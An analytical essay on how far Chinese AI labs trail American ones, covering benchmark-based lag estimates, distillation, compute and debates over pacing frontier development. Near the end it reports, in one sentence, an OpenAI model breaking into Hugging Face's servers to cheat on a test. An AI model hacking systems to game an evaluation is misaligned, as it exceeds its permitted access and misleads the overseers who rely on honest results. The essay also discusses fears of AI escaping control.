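Suppose three American labs each release a notable model every six weeks on average, at random times, for a combined rate of one every two weeks. The chance of an American release in the week before any given Chinese one is then 39%, and the chance of one within a week on either side is 63%. Chance alone would therefore produce a match within a week in seven or eight of the twelve rows. The table has six, or seven if Sonnet 4.6 came within a week of the February group, which is no more than expected by chance. However, a longer list of American models would produce closer matches.

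Some of the matches are accidental. Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.1 in response to an announcement Anthropic made the same day. GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, both use a looped design, which passes a text through the same layers several times. Willison came across both within about a week. Three days is far too little time to copy a design and train a model with it, so the two companies probably drew on the same earlier research.

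Even a quick response usually takes longer than a few days. An engineer at Z.ai told White that he gets a month before each launch to make sure popular software runs the new model well. A lab can release a finished model a little earlier or hold it until after a rival's launch, but this changes the release date much more than the rate of progress.

A fair test would start with a list of major releases in both countries, chosen before anyone compared the dates. Researchers would need the labs' planned launch dates, to see whether news about a rival led them to change those dates. They would also need the dates of rumours, since labs reacted in February 2026 to a DeepSeek model that didn't arrive for another two months. They could then shift the American dates at random thousands of times, keeping Spring Festival and other events fixed, and count how often the shifted dates matched the Chinese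 releases as well as the real ones did.

Unexpectedly strong releases would be especially useful for testing whether domestic competition matters more, because rivals couldn't have planned around them. For example, few people expected R1 to be as good as it was. If Chinese labs brought launches forward after such releases from DeepSeek or Moonshot, but not after equally surprising ones from Anthropic or OpenAI, that would be evidence that it does. The test would also have to measure how much the models improved.

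### Does competition at home pass on American influence?

Chinese labs may be competing with one another to reach goals that American labs set. DeepSeek's R1 frightened Moonshot's investors, but R1 was a reasoning model, and OpenAI had pioneered those. If every other Chinese lab watched only DeepSeek, and DeepSeek watched OpenAI, American progress would still affect them all.

Recode China AI gives a more recent example. Many researchers had thought a model could become highly capable by learning from text alone. Google's Gemini 3 cast doubt on this, and Moonshot and Alibaba soon released their first flagship models trained on both text and images. But Moonshot's model, K2.5, came out only ten weeks after Gemini 3, and Moonshot had trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Collecting that much data, training on it and testing the result in ten weeks would have been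 very fast. More likely, Moonshot had already started and Gemini 3 made it more confident.

American influence may also reach Chinese labs through the data they buy. AI Proem's contacts described a frontier lab, such as Google's, paying around $10 million for a set of expert-written examples that the supplier can't resell for one or two months. After that, they said, Chinese labs can buy part of the same set for $1–2 million. If this is true, Chinese labs are competing with one another using data made to American specifications, and part of their lag comes from waiting for the resale restriction to end. The claim is unverified, and it doesn't explain improvements that come from pretraining.

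Some of the domestic investors who press Chinese labs to outdo one another may be investing because of American actions. To Vima reports that Beijing, knowing that Washington can cut off foreign access to the best American models, is supporting Chinese developers through a national fund and easier rules for stock-market listings. Nearly half of all equity investment in China in the first half of 2026 went into AI, mostly from government-backed funds.

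The reply is weaker on cost. Chinese labs compete on low prices, memory-saving designs and the ability to run on Chinese chips, and in these areas they copy one another at least as much as they copy Americans. Moonshot and Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's attention methods without any American lab proving them first.

虎嗅网 ends its August article by asking whether Chinese AI companies now compete mainly with OpenAI and Anthropic or with one another. When a Chinese lab sets a launch date, cuts prices at home or raises funding, its closest competitor is usually another Chinese lab. American labs have more influence than domestic rivals over which abilities Chinese labs try to build, and they are becoming more direct commercial rivals as Chinese labs sell more abroad. Moonshot said in February that its overseas revenue from selling access to its models had quadrupled since November. In October it priced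 Kimi K3.1 Pro at $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 and the same price OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol.

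## What the size of the gap can and cannot show

Release dates are poor evidence of who influences whom. The lag in ability between Chinese and American labs seems more useful, because a lab that depended heavily on American work ought to stay some distance behind it. But estimates of the lag made in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to a year, partly because of differences in how it is calculated.

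### Turning scores into months

To measure the lag, an analyst chooses a test or a combined index, takes the best Chinese model's score, and works out when American models reached the same level. American models rarely have exactly that score, so the analyst has to decide what to compare.

Suppose American labs release a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and a Chinese lab releases one that scores 104 in October. Counting from the January model gives a lag of nine months, which is too long because the Chinese model scores higher than that, and counting from the July model gives three months, which is too short because it scores lower. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 104 in mid-March, which gives a lag of about six and a half months.

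With more models, an analyst can fit a trend line for each country and measure the distance between the lines. This reduces the effect of chance in release dates, but it can hide a real leap, because one excellent model barely moves the line.

The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used all these methods on Kimi K3 soon after its launch in July. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, K3 was 4.4 months behind the American model just above it and 5.3 months behind the one just below. The trend lines were 6.1 months apart. These figures are provisional because the blogger calculated K3's score from early results.

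All three figures measure how long ago American labs were where Chinese labs are now. A forward-looking lag estimates how long Chinese labs will take to match today's best American model. From the same trend lines, scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. The forward-looking lag is less certain, but it matters more to a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare for a dangerous new ability.

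### What goes into an index

Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both combine many tests with a method that examiners developed for comparing students. CAISI (2026) uses this formula:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. It gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

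Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score so far and counting how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point as equal. In the example above, the lag is three months in October and five in December if no better Chinese model has appeared. The lag therefore grows each day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops.

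Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its index, third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On this index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or 2.9 months by trend line. Artificial Analysis sets the index's weights by hand. According to scaling01, 58% of the weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, so the index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

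### Stanford's 39 points

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relies partly on Arena, a website where people vote on which model they prefer. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, a gap of 39 points.

Some press reports, including Blockport's *China Narrows AI Lead Over U.S. to 39 Arena Points* (2026), also say that America led by more than 1,300 points in May 2023. This is almost certainly a mistake. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's best model at 1,322 in early 2023, so a lead of 1,300 would have left the best Chinese model with about 20 points, but the chart in Stanford HAI's report begins near 1,000. Somebody probably mistook OpenAI's score for its lead, which was more likely a little over 300.

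The gap still narrowed a great deal. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a model with a 300-point lead wins about 85% of votes and one with a 39-point lead wins about 56%. Nearly all of the narrowing had happened by February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by five points.

Stanford also describes the 39 points as a gap of 2.7%, but that percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the percentage to 1.6% without changing any votes.

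Other percentages in the news are also hard to convert into time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. When the leading models approach full marks on a test, the percentage gap shrinks even if the followers remain just as many months behind.

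### Estimates in months

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also tests. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi gives a personal judgement instead of a calculation. The table includes their estimates.

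| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
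| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Leading open-weight models, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 2.9 months |
| thezvi | July 2026 | Kimi K3, overall | at least 4 months, probably 6 |

Some people put the lag lower still. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". K3 did come out within weeks of the two American models that outscored it. Liang Wenfeng gave no method for his figures, which ranged from six months to two years.

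The trend is easier to see when each comparison uses a single method. On Epoch's index, the lag peaked at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. AISI found a lag in cyber capabilities of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. CAISI's estimate of the lag in general ability fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. Chinese labs therefore seem to have narrowed the gap in the first half of 2026.

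AI models now improve more in a month than they used to, so a lag can shrink in months while the difference in ability stays as large as before. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models amounted to eight index points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

### Why the same model gets different answers

V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, but CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some it had never published. V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

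DeepSeek's model could have done poorly on PortBench because DeepSeek tuned it to public tests, or because its training data included problems similar to those in the tests. PortBench could also just measure a skill that DeepSeek neglected. GLM-5.2 had the same weakness, which makes tuning somewhat more likely, since Z.ai trained its model separately.

CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip rules, so a sceptic might suspect it of favouring American models. It chose its tests in advance, which is a good safeguard against that. Britain's AISI found a similar lag in cyber skills, though it says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

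The size of the gap depends even more on which skill is measured. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 leads in one kind of programming and is far behind in mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at attacking computer systems.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, by users' votes | 1,679 points | 1,631 points (Claude Fable 5) |
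| FrontierMath Tier 4, expert-level mathematics | about 39% | close to 90% for some |
| Simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 tasks |

On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old at the time. This was hard to see from Moonshot's launch charts. Of the 35 tests Moonshot published, 24 covered images or agents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics tests and none on cybersecurity. K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the tests, even though Moonshot had selected them.

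Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the measured one. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models that summer because the law on releasing them was unclear. If so, K3 looked closer partly because those companies hadn't released their best models. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but Nathan Lambert thinks they release finished ones much sooner than American labs do.

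This may explain why Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a longer figure of six to twelve months for cyber abilities in May 2026. He knew what Mythos could do, and he may have been estimating how long Chinese labs would need to match it. AISI's shorter figure comes from comparing GLM-5.2 with American models from November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos appeared. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jump. Anthropic also sells the models whose lead Amodei was describing, so AISI's measurement deserves more trust within its scope.

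### Why a steady lag does not prove dependence

A lab that waited for each American advance and then copied it would stay a fairly constant distance behind. So would a lab that never looked at an American model, as long as it had a constant fraction of its rivals' compute and used the same published research.

Suppose both countries' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and better methods, available to everyone, make each chip three times as useful every year. Effective compute, which counts both improvements, then grows 7.5-fold a year. The lag is:

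lag in years = ln(American compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ ln(7.5)

With a tenth of the compute, the Chinese lab will always be about 14 months behind. If distilling American models reduces its effective disadvantage from ten times to two and a half, it will always be five or six months behind. The lag is steady in both cases, and dependence changes only its size. In principle, one could then estimate how much a lab depends on America from the size of its lag, but nobody knows the compute ratio or the value of shared research well enough to do so.

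Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap has changed little, and that this is why the gap in ability has changed little too. But Epoch has better data on individual training runs than on whole companies, and for training runs the compute gap has grown somewhat.

### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

The clearest test would be a long lull in American progress while Chinese labs' chip supply kept growing as usual. Chinese progress wouldn't slow immediately, because a lab seven months behind would still have seven months of American work to learn from. A slowdown that began after roughly that delay would be good evidence that Chinese labs depend on American work. No such lull has occurred recently. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

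America did speed up, which provided the opposite test. Models without reasoning had improved by only six points a year. Chinese labs kept up with the faster pace, and their best score rose from about GPT-4's level in May 2024 to 145 in July 2025, or around 16 points a year. American work probably contributed to this increase, as it did to R1, but researchers everywhere were turning to reinforcement learning, so shared research could explain much of it.

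Chinese labs then stalled while American labs kept improving. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November and DeepSeek V3.2 144.6 in December. The best American score rose from about 143 to 147 between December 2024 and April 2025, and then from 147 to 154 between July and December 2025. Chinese labs therefore had plenty of recent American progress to copy, but copying it was not enough to raise their scores.

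A shortage of compute is a plausible reason. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and that training K2 Thinking, ten months later, took about the same. Its rough figure for GPT-5 is 16 times as high. Compute can't be the whole explanation, though, because Alibaba's Qwen3-Max probably used over three times as much as K2 Thinking and scored no better. The scores also have margins of error of two points or more, so Chinese models may have improved slightly without a clear change in the index.

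Another clue is how the gap varies between skills. A lab that learns mainly from American models' answers should be furthest behind on skills for which American companies block those answers, as they often do for cyberattacks. K3 fits this pattern, and The Decoder treats the model's poor cyber results as support for the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude.

GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic also accuses its developer, Z.ai, of distillation, but CAISI found the model about four months behind on cyber skills and six months behind overall. Z.ai's reported attempt to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills can't explain the smaller cyber gap, because Fable came out only days before GLM-5.2. K3's lead in building web pages is also hard to attribute to copying alone, because a model trained only to imitate Claude would be unlikely to beat it so clearly.

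Losing access to American models and chips should provide better evidence, but any effect on the lag is still a forecast. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview by March 2027, which is a useful baseline because the prediction came before Anthropic's October safeguards and the November chip rule. If no Chinese model has matched it by the end of June, the labs will probably have slowed down, but we won't be able to tell from the missed date alone whether they lacked chips or Claude's answers.

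## What would happen in China if American labs slowed down

American companies and officials are trying to hold Chinese labs back with tighter safeguards and chip rules while American labs carry on. In the summer of 2026, many of the people who build the American models asked for a way to slow all labs down.

On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress. More than 1,100 people signed at first, and nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). The signatories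 include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

According to Fortune (2026), the signatories want the tools in case slowing down ever becomes necessary, but the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He also proposed agreements among companies in democracies and eventually with China.

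According to an announcement on 30 November, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI had also slowed its internal development, "at a real competitive cost", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

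The obvious objection to a slowdown is that China would pull ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that America would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium on AI development. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei shares the worry. He wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger America and the world.

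### The dependence argument

One reply is that Chinese progress depends on American progress. If American labs discovered less and released weaker models, Chinese labs would have less to learn from and would slow down too. America might then be able to slow down alone without losing its lead.

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made this argument in 2023 in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess". They wanted to show that regulating American AI wouldn't hand the lead to China. They had heard from Chinese researchers that China's language models were at least two or three years behind, and they thought Chinese labs advanced largely by reproducing and adjusting foreign research. They compared China to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of faster ones, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

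They also found 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. Relying on Nvidia chips is a different kind of dependence, because China wouldn't lose any chips if an American lab paused its research.

The slipstream comparison fits less well now because China's lag has shrunk from years to months and American labs have adopted some Chinese methods. But Chinese labs now train on American models' answers on a scale that nobody described in 2023, so that link to American labs has become stronger.

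The newsletter post *America First* revived the argument soon after the letter appeared. It points out that some people who accuse Chinese labs of copying American models also warn that China would overtake America if America slowed down. If copying explains most of China's progress, that warning is hard to believe. In that case, slowing the development of American models might slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty.

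The post describes this as speculation with little data behind it. Much of its evidence comes from posts on X, including one researcher's rough guess at how much of Kimi K3's ability came from American models. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability derives from public American models. This would be very useful to know, but at least as hard to estimate as the effect of distillation.

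The two claims in the post are also more compatible than they seem. A lab can get half its progress from copying and still make enough progress on its own to overtake a rival that stops.

### How much lead a slowdown would cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. He estimates that the safety rules under discussion when he wrote, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers, would add 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round perhaps another 1%. With both rounds in place, America could train models about 9.8 times as large as China's instead of ten times.

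By his conversion from compute to time, that would shorten America's lead by only three to six days. Even if he has underestimated the loss tenfold, the lead would shrink by little more than a month or two. He adds that rules requiring labs to guard their models could widen the lead by making the models harder for Chinese spies to steal.

This is a convincing defence of light regulation, but it doesn't apply to a real slowdown. By the same conversion, halving American labs' training compute would set them back four to seven months, which is about as long as most recent estimates of the lag. Alexander doesn't claim otherwise, and says that most people who want to pause AI want China to pause as well.

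Parrack (2026) defends a real slowdown in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He thinks America's main advantage is having nine times as much AI compute as China, and that its lead of a few months in research matters less. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which lets it do research roughly 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese lab's speed with under a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. If a Chinese lab got too close, the American one could speed up again.

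Parrack also doubts that a sprint is as fast as it looks. By the time he wrote in October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

Parrack's plan depends on America noticing in time that its lead is disappearing. Estimates of the lag for a single Chinese model can differ by several months, and a Chinese lab could keep its best model private. Parrack considers that America might lose its lead by accident. To follow his plan, the American government would need much better measurements than anyone has published.

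### An illustration: three versions of China

A simple calculation shows why the two sides can agree about today's lag and still disagree about what a slowdown would do. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that the best American model improves by 12 points a year on some index of ability, and that the best Chinese model is 6 points, or six months, behind. Chinese progress follows this formula:

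Chinese points per year = a + k × gap

*a* is the yearly progress Chinese labs would make with no American lead to learn from, and *k* is how much each point of lead adds to it. The table gives three scenarios for China. In all three, Chinese models now gain 12 points a year, so the gap stays at 6 points as long as American models keep improving at their current rate.

| Chinese labs | a | k | If America stops | If America halves its speed |
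|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 12 | 0 | Level in 6 months | Level in a year |
| Partly dependent | 6 | 1 | Level in about 8 months | Gap shrinks towards zero (2.2 points after a year) |
| Fully dependent | 0 | 2 | Never level (0.8 points behind after a year) | Gap settles at 3 points |

The partly dependent labs slow down as they catch up, because they have less left to copy. If American labs stop, the partly dependent labs' pace has halved by the time they catch up. This delays them by about two months compared with the independent labs, a surprisingly small difference.

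In the last case, China would still be six months behind, even though the gap of 3 points is half the old one, because American labs would now take six months to gain 3 points. Anyone who measured the lag in months would see no change, although both countries had slowed by half.

The people who signed the letter care less about who leads than about how much time the world has to prepare. Suppose they worry about a model 12 points better than today's best. At current speed, an American lab will build it in a year. If American labs stop and Chinese labs are fully independent, a Chinese lab will build it in 18 months, so stopping delays the model by exactly the length of the lag. If Chinese labs are partly dependent, they will need about 32 months, because they move at half speed once they have nobody to follow, and if they are fully dependent, they will never build it.

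Halving the speed of American labs would gain six months if Chinese labs are independent, and a year in the other two cases. If Chinese labs are partly dependent, America would still be ahead at the end of that extra year. Stopping completely would gain 20 months in that case, but America would lose its lead. A government that believed in partial dependence would therefore have to decide whether it cared more about gaining time or staying ahead.

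### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for changes in how Chinese labs work. A lab with nobody to follow can move its people from matching rivals to trying new ideas. DeepSeek had developed its own reinforcement learning algorithm before OpenAI announced o1, so at least one lab has some experience developing new ideas.

The "never" in the last row of the table is its least believable entry. If fully dependent labs responded to an American stop by making just 3 points of progress a year on their own, a quarter of their former speed, they would catch up in less than ten months. But they would then improve very slowly, so the slowdown would still have gained a lot of time.

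Tencent's Yao Shunyu thought that Chinese researchers avoided problems nobody had shown to be solvable. If he is right, *a* would rise slowly when Chinese labs first took the lead. More capable models might speed up that rise by doing some of the research, and Amodei says such models have been driving American progress since about the summer. Chinese labs that reached today's American level could use their own models in the same way, though with far fewer chips to run them on.

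The formula also assumes that a wider gap always makes Chinese labs improve faster, which recent history doesn't support. The American lead on Epoch AI's index grew from about two points to nine between July and December 2025. With the partly dependent numbers, the formula predicts that Chinese models would gain about four points in those months. They gained nothing, perhaps because the labs lacked the compute to use what they could see, in which case *k* depends partly on chips.

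An American slowdown could also free chips for Chinese labs. American labs that stopped training would need fewer chips, and Nvidia and the owners of data centres would look for other customers. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that without smuggling America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Smuggling would reduce that ratio to ten, and allowing sales of advanced chips could reduce it to about two. If the American government slowed its own labs and then gave in to chipmakers that wanted to sell to Chinese labs, China could speed up even if it had depended heavily on American research.

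Strict controls would slow Chinese labs. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that in July these labs still trained their best models largely on chips abroad. The November rule may therefore slow them down whatever American labs do.

Researchers could also move to Chinese labs, and Yao has already gone from OpenAI to Tencent. A long halt would leave some of America's best AI scientists with little to do in their field. Amodei's delay avoids this problem because Anthropic has given its researchers other work, but a halt that closed whole teams would not.

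### Stopping releases and stopping research

American labs could stop releasing new models to the public while continuing to improve them internally. *America First* presents this as an opportunity, because Chinese labs would have nothing new to copy. The American lead would then grow, even though it would appear to shrink when measured by publicly released models.

That would protect America's lead but would do little for the people who wrote the letter. They fear that AI research inside the labs will get out of control, and most of that research happens before a release. The incident that alarmed many of them also began inside a lab, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on a test (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*).

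American labs could also stop research but keep selling their existing models. Chinese labs could then keep distilling those models until they had learned all they could from them. A company that wanted both countries to slow down would have to do less research and protect its existing models.

### Withheld models as a partial test

American labs have already kept some of their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Researchers can treat such cases as small natural experiments. If Chinese labs depend on the outputs of the best American models, they should have been slow to match the abilities that only Mythos had.

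The experiment is weak. Anthropic withheld the model but publicly described its abilities, so Chinese labs still learned that such a model was possible. The news may even have sped up DeepSeek by prompting Liang Wenfeng to raise money. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 only nine weeks after the announcement, and Chinese labs could learn from that model. American research never paused. At best, the case tests how much Chinese labs need a model's answers, not what they would do if American discoveries stopped.

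A better test would track the Chinese lag in separate skills over time. Suppose the lag in hacking, which Anthropic restricts tightly, grew from five months to nine after April, while the lag in ordinary programming grew from five to six. The extra three months would roughly measure how far the restrictions had set Chinese labs back in hacking. Researchers would have to choose the benchmarks in advance and allow for labs that don't care about hacking.

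The evidence so far is mixed, since Kimi K3 was especially weak at hacking but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was not.

We can learn even less from Anthropic's six-week delay. Epoch AI has measured American progress at 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, which is smaller than the index's margin of error. Other American labs are still training models, and the delay doesn't affect the Claude models that customers already use.

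The delay still matters to Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese labs didn't slow down, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

### Would Beijing press on?

China has several reasons to keep developing AI that don't depend on American research. Its labs would still compete with one another for customers and investors, and the government would still want AI in factories and hospitals. An American pause would also help Chinese companies abroad, because many customers would have little reason to pay more for Claude once a cheaper Chinese model was as good.

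In an undated thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called DMMF questioned whether China would build AGI at all if Western companies stopped, given its trouble getting chips and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the Communist Party. Another user suggested that China could be more careful if it no longer had to look competitive in a race. A third, who had spent almost a decade in China, replied that China loses nothing by preaching restraint while it is so far behind, and would talk differently if it were closer to AGI.

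China is now much closer to the US in AI, and its officials have rejected the idea of slowing down. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The commerce ministry also criticised the essay. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling.

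From China's side, Amodei was offering to discuss a joint slowdown while asking his government to impose one on China immediately, so it would have been strange for Beijing to welcome this. The replies are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond if American labs slowed down first and asked for nothing in return.

Several Chinese commentators treated the debate as a trick. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that "no company will actually slow down" and that each one just wants its rivals to. Anthropic's delay is a counterexample, but probably too small to change his mind. State media tend to quote experts who agree with the government.

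The most detailed Chinese response came on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China shouldn't restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another." Gong Ke, who runs a state-backed AI strategy institute, objected to a few chief executives setting the pace. He wanted the pace to depend on evidence and the market, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Faisal takes these remarks from a report in the South China Morning Post.

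People inside the labs give different reasons. Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek, where he writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on its chips. He wrote in a September blog post, which spread widely in China, that AI would soon be as good at his job as he was. He said that if he worked slowly, other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

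If American labs slowed down, Liu would have fewer competitors, but he would still face Alibaba and Moonshot. A slowdown would affect his other motive more. He says he stays at DeepSeek because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to control the most advanced AI, and wants everyone to have it cheaply. He would have less to fear from Anthropic if it stopped advancing its AI. Liu is one researcher, and DeepSeek hasn't endorsed his post, though Zhang found that Chinese readers overwhelmingly supported it.

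Chinese labs told Graylin in July that they treat safety mainly as complying with government rules, which they already found burdensome. Several people argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more chips, because labs short of compute skimp on testing. That argument suits their commercial interests, but it may also be true. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement.

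The dependence argument could still hold despite these statements, because it doesn't require China's consent. However much Gao insists on development and however hard Liu works, their labs would slow down if they needed American discoveries and stopped getting them. The statements matter more to the plan for a joint slowdown, which would need China's agreement. They also suggest that Chinese labs would probably try to replace the lost discoveries with their own research, which would undermine the strongest version of the dependence argument.

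Scott Singer, in his joint article with Anton Leicht, expects that Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Gao would already accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives, a category that could include some of the self-improving AI that the letter's signatories fear. Graylin found in July that Chinese labs gave little priority to the risk of losing control of AI, but self-improving AI took up much of the discussion at the December forum. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.
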